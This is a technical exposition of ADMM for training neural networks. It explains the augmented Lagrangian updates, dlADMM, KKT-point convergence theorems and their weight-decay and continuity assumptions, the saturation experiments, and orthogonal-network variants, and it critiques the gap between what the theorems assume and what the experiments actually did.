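The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) uses the same auxiliary variables as block coordinate descent (BCD). It assigns both a penalty and a multiplier to each mismatch between an auxiliary value and the layer's actual output, and adjusts the multiplier until the mismatch disappears. Existing theorems guarantee convergence to stationary points, and the best-known one requires so much weight decay that the trained network's outputs are close to zero.

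### One hidden layer, step by step

Let X hold the inputs, one column per example, and Y the targets. V₁ and V₂ are auxiliary matrices for the outputs of the hidden and the final layer. Training a network with weight decay λ then means minimising

½‖V₂ − Y‖² + (λ/2)(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²)

subject to V₁ = σ(W₁X) and V₂ = W₂V₁. The augmented Lagrangian 𝓛 adds two terms for each constraint:

⟨Λ₁, σ(W₁X) − V₁⟩ + (β₁/2)‖σ(W₁X) − V₁‖² + ⟨Λ₂, W₂V₁ − V₂⟩ + (β₂/2)‖W₂V₁ − V₂‖².

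The brackets denote the sum of products of matching entries. The matrices Λ₁ and Λ₂ are the multipliers, with one entry per neuron and example, and β₁ and β₂ are penalty strengths. *On ADMM in Deep Learning* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2019) starts with a forward pass and zero multipliers, then repeats the following sweep.

1. Update W₂ by least squares with weight decay, which has an exact formula.
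2. Update W₁. The exact problem is nonlinear, so they replace the squared mismatch with a quadratic approximation around the current weights, which also has an exact solution.
3. Update V₁, a compromise between the hidden layer's output and the values that W₂ would map to V₂.
4. Set V₂ to (Y + Λ₂ + β₂W₂V₁)/(1 + β₂).
5. Add β₁(σ(W₁X) − V₁) to Λ₁ and β₂(W₂V₁ − V₂) to Λ₂.

The method needs a lot of memory. With three hidden neurons, one output and 100 examples, V₁ and V₂ together have 400 entries and the multipliers have another 400, while the network has only 13 parameters.

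A one-variable problem, minimising x² subject to x = 1, shows the effect of step 5. With the fixed penalty (x − 1)², the best x is 0.5, and a penalty 100 times as strong gives 0.990. No finite penalty gives exactly 1. ADMM repeatedly minimises x² + Λ(1 − x) + (1 − x)² over x and then adds 2(1 − x) to Λ. Starting from Λ = 0, with the penalty kept at its original strength, x takes the values 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, halving the error each time, while Λ approaches 2.

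If ADMM converges on a network, all mismatches go to zero. The objective then equals the true loss plus weight decay, which rules out the false progress that BCD made on one input with two labels. Before convergence, the mismatches are not zero, so computing the true loss requires a forward pass.

### The first versions and dlADMM

Taylor and colleagues applied ADMM to neural networks in 2016. As with BCD, many processors can share the work, and speed grows roughly in proportion to their number. The weight updates are the bottleneck because each one inverts a matrix with a row and a column for every neuron in a layer. *ADMM for Efficient Deep Learning with Global Convergence* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) reports that training a network with just 300 neurons took more than 7,000 cores. The method also had no convergence proof.

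Wang and colleagues addressed both problems with an algorithm called dlADMM. It replaces the matrix inversions with quadratic approximations, so the number of operations per update grows with the square of the layer width instead of the cube. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, that is a million operations instead of a billion, ignoring constants. Each iteration updates the layers from last to first, then from first to last.

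The paper's title and abstract claim "global convergence", which here means that from any starting point the iterates have at least one limit point and every limit point is critical. *A Convergent ADMM Framework for Efficient Neural Network Training* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2021), a later version that also covers networks for graph data, instead claims convergence to a critical point in its abstract.

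The critical point belongs to a relaxed problem, in which only the last layer's constraint has a multiplier and all other mismatches are penalised with a fixed weight ν/2. At a critical point, the mismatch in the last hidden layer equals, up to sign, the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the hidden outputs, divided by ν. This mismatch is zero on every example if the network interpolates the data. An under-parameterised network generally leaves an error on most examples, so mismatches remain at the end of training and shrink only as ν grows.

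The theorem makes three assumptions:

- ρ, the penalty strength on the last layer's constraint, is greater than 2H, where H bounds how fast the gradient of the loss function can change;
- the objective grows without limit whenever the unknowns do;
- the update of each activation's input z has a closed formula that depends continuously on the other variables.

Under these assumptions, the smallest squared change in the variables over the first k iterations shrinks faster than 1/k.

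The ReLU doesn't meet the third assumption, although Wang and colleagues state that it does. Suppose the layer below supplies the value q and the neuron's auxiliary output is 1. The update chooses z to minimise (z − q)² + (1 − max(z, 0))². For q below −0.414, the best z is q, and the neuron is off. As q rises past −0.414, the best z becomes (q + 1)/2, so z jumps from −0.414 to 0.293. The proof uses continuity to show that successive values of z get closer together, and this step fails at the jump. The theorem may still hold, but it would need a different argument or a term that penalises large changes in z.

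The experiments also fall outside the theorem. Wang and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. They report that dlADMM outperformed most of the methods they compared it with, including SGD. However, ρ was at most 10⁻⁵ until the end of the 200 iterations. For the cross-entropy loss, 2H is 1 if the loss is a sum over examples and about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ if it is an average over MNIST's 55,000 training images, so ρ was too small for the theorem either way. With ν = 10⁻⁶, a gradient of only 10⁻⁵ allows a mismatch of 10. The networks also have about 1.8 million parameters for 550,000 conditions, so they are not under-parameterised.

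### KKT points and the chain rule

Zeng and colleagues keep a multiplier on every layer and prove that the iterates converge to a single Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point. At a KKT point of a constrained problem, all constraints hold, and some choice of multipliers makes the gradient of the Lagrangian zero in every other variable. For the network with one hidden layer, this means that V₁ = σ(W₁X), V₂ = W₂V₁ and

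- Λ₂ = V₂ − Y,
- Λ₁ = W₂ᵀΛ₂,
- λW₂ + Λ₂V₁ᵀ = 0,
- λW₁ + (Λ₁ ⊙ σ′(W₁X))Xᵀ = 0,

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The multiplier Λ₂ is the output error, and Λ₁ is the same error passed back through W₂. These are the quantities that backpropagation computes with the chain rule. Substituting them into the last two equations gives the gradient of the training loss with weight decay, set to zero. The weights at a KKT point are therefore a stationary point of the original regularised problem, with no auxiliary variables left over. During training, the multipliers need not match the backpropagated errors.

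The theorem covers any number of layers N up to √n, if the activation is smooth and bounded with bounded first and second derivatives. The sigmoid and tanh qualify, but the ReLU does not. The theorem has no condition relating the number of parameters to the number of examples. The average squared gradient of 𝓛 over K sweeps falls as 1/K, as with BCD.

The proof has to account for the multiplier step, which raises 𝓛, whereas every step of BCD lowers its objective. After each sweep, Λ₂ equals V₂ − Y. From the second sweep on, a change in V₂ of squared size s therefore changes Λ₂ by the same amount, which raises 𝓛 by s/β₂. The update of V₂ itself lowers 𝓛 by at least (1 + β₂)s/2. At β₂ = 3.5, the smallest value the theorem allows, the rise is about 0.29s and the fall is at least 2.25s.

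The hidden layer is harder to control because Λ₁ also depends on W₂ and on the latest change in V₂. If the weight matrices start with norm 1, the hidden layer's penalty must be at least 16 times the output layer's, which makes it at least 56. In deeper networks, the penalties increase exponentially towards the input. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 2,000 examples, the first layer's penalty is about 43,000, ignoring constants. The weight decay must also be large enough that the weight updates reduce 𝓛 by enough to offset its remaining increases. The rest of the proof uses the Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz inequality, as for BCD.

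### A penalty that leaves almost no output

For one hidden layer, Zeng and colleagues write that the weight decay, measured against the average squared error, can shrink like n^(−1/4) as the number of examples grows. But the explicit conditions in the paper's appendix, from which this theorem follows as a special case, also require

λ ≥ 168nd,

where d is the width of the last hidden layer. Relative to the average squared error, that is a weight decay of at least 168d, which does not shrink with n. For any data set and any depth, a penalty of this size forces the network's outputs towards zero. Let V be the final outputs at the KKT point, W the last weight matrix and U the last hidden layer's outputs, so that V = WU.

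1. Multiplying the KKT equation for W by W and summing over all entries gives λ‖W‖² + ‖V‖² = ⟨Y, V⟩, which is at most ‖Y‖‖V‖.
2. The entries of U lie between −1 and 1 for the sigmoid and tanh, so ‖V‖² is at most nd‖W‖². With λ ≥ 168nd, the term λ‖W‖² is then at least 168‖V‖².
3. Together these give 169‖V‖² ≤ ‖Y‖‖V‖, so ‖V‖ is at most ‖Y‖/169.

The outputs are therefore less than 0.6 per cent of the size of the targets, so the squared error is at least 98.8 per cent of what an all-zero output would give. The sigmoid networks of Gopalani and Mukherjee have a similar trade-off, but their threshold allows a partial fit.

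For one hidden layer and data scaled as in the theorem, with ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1, the KKT point is the global minimum of the penalised loss. By the calculation above, every stationary point has tiny output weights. Where the output weights are that small, the negative curvature of the unpenalised loss is below 0.3 in magnitude for the sigmoid, while the penalty adds curvature of at least 168 in every direction. The penalised loss is thus strongly convex on a convex region that contains all its stationary points, so it has only one. Any method that converges to a stationary point would therefore converge to this useless network.

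### Saturation experiments

Zeng and colleagues were mainly interested in saturation. The slope of the sigmoid is at most ¼ and falls to 0.00005 at an input of 10. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all later layers, so five layers shrink the gradient at least a thousandfold unless large weights make up for it. Like BCD, ADMM avoids this product. Zeng and colleagues call ADMM gradient-free, although its update for a hidden layer's weights still contains the slope of that layer's own activation.

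In their simulations they set λ = 10⁻⁶ and β = 1 for every layer. They compared ADMM with SGD on 2,000 training examples, trying one to five hidden layers, several widths and several scales of starting weights. The table gives the mean squared error on clean test data for the best setting of each method, averaged over 20 runs. The training labels for the last two tasks contain noise.

| Target | ADMM, sigmoid | SGD, sigmoid | SGD, ReLU |
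|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| uv | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| max(\|x₁\| + \|x₂\| − 1, 0) | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Smooth radial function | 9.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

ADMM had the lowest error on all four tasks, by a factor of several thousand or more on the first two. It also worked over a wider range of starting weights. The comparison used plain SGD with one fixed step-size schedule, not Adam or batch normalisation, which practitioners use to reduce such problems.

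The best ADMM network for x² has about 10,400 parameters, five times the number of examples, so its tiny error is not evidence about under-parameterised training. The best network for the third target is under-parameterised, with five hidden layers of five neurons, or about 140 parameters. But both input coordinates lie between 0.75 and 1.125, where this target equals x₁ + x₂ − 1, so linear regression could learn it.

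The theorem does not explain these results because, for two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 2,000 examples, it requires λ to be at least 33.6 million, about 3 × 10¹³ times the value used in the experiments. Zeng and colleagues suggest that with a small λ the KKT point should be close to the best fit. A small λ makes the penalised loss nearly equal to the training loss, but a KKT point can still be a spurious local minimum.

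They also tested the method on real data. One task was to predict whether an earthquake was felt strongly at a given place, using 4,173 training records.

| Inputs | ADMM, sigmoid | SGD, sigmoid | SGD, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.5% | 68.0% | 72.3% |
| Standardised | 81.3% | 80.8% | 81.3% |

Standardising the inputs, a routine step that shifts and scales each one to mean zero and variance one, removed nearly all of ADMM's advantage. On a set of face images, ADMM reached 100 per cent training accuracy, which Zeng and colleagues took as a sign that it usually finds a global optimum. But accuracy only requires the correct class to have the largest output, so the squared loss can still be well above its minimum. SGD reached 99.98 per cent with the sigmoid and 99.94 per cent with the ReLU, and slightly higher test accuracy with the ReLU.

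### Orthogonal networks

A newer theorem, from *Splitting and Alternating Minimization Methods for Training Orthogonal Deep Feedforward Networks* (Wang and Xu, 2026), covers ReLU and leaky ReLU networks whose weight matrices must have orthonormal rows or columns. This constraint keeps the weights bounded, so the proof doesn't need the huge weight decay.

Their method, OrthALM, has separate auxiliary variables for the input and output of each activation, and a copy of each weight matrix that is kept exactly orthogonal. All constraints have multipliers. The objective is the average squared error plus small penalties on the biases and neuron inputs. These penalties can have any positive strength. OrthALM differs from ADMM in what it does between multiplier updates.

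1. It sweeps through the blocks until the gradient of the augmented Lagrangian is below a tolerance ε. Every block has an exact formula, and the updates of the orthogonal copies and of the neurons' inputs include a term that discourages large changes.
2. It updates the multipliers and lowers the tolerance.
3. If the largest mismatch has not shrunk by a set factor, it raises the penalty strength.

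The inner loop stops after on the order of 1/ε² sweeps, where ε is the tolerance. Lowering ε by a factor of ten can therefore take 100 times as many sweeps, or more if the penalty strength has risen. Wang and Xu prove that all mismatches tend to zero, that the iterates have at least one limit point, and that every limit point is a KKT point of the regularised problem. Zeng and colleagues prove convergence to a single point, but only for smooth activations.

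The proof for dlADMM lacks the term that discourages large changes. With this term, the best input to a ReLU neuron can still jump when other variables change slightly, but each jump lowers the objective by at least a fixed multiple of the square of the jump's size. The objective is bounded below for fixed multipliers, so only finitely many jumps of any given size can occur within one inner loop.

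Wang and Xu also tested a faster variant, OrthADMM, which performs one sweep per multiplier update and drops the regularisation and the terms that limit changes. It has no convergence guarantee. In their experiments, it was fastest in most comparisons and had competitive test accuracy, but OrthALM reached lower training errors and smaller mismatches in most configurations.

### Whether ADMM can reach a global minimum

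No ADMM theorem for nonlinear deep networks appears to guarantee a global minimum of the training loss. The one-hidden-layer result above guarantees a global minimum only for a loss that the penalty dominates. Akiyama's result for BCD, which uses penalties without multipliers, comes closest but requires linearly independent inputs.

The multipliers do not help ADMM reach a global minimum, because they only enforce the constraints. At any stationary point of the regularised training loss, a forward pass gives auxiliary variables and a backward pass gives multipliers that together satisfy every KKT condition. Spurious minima therefore satisfy the KKT conditions just as global minima do. For example, in a tanh network without biases, setting all weights to zero gives a KKT point for every data set and every strength of weight decay, however well the network could fit the data. A proof that ADMM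 reaches a global minimum would have to show that it avoids such points. Existing proofs use only the sizes of the steps and the gradient, which are the same at good and bad stationary points.
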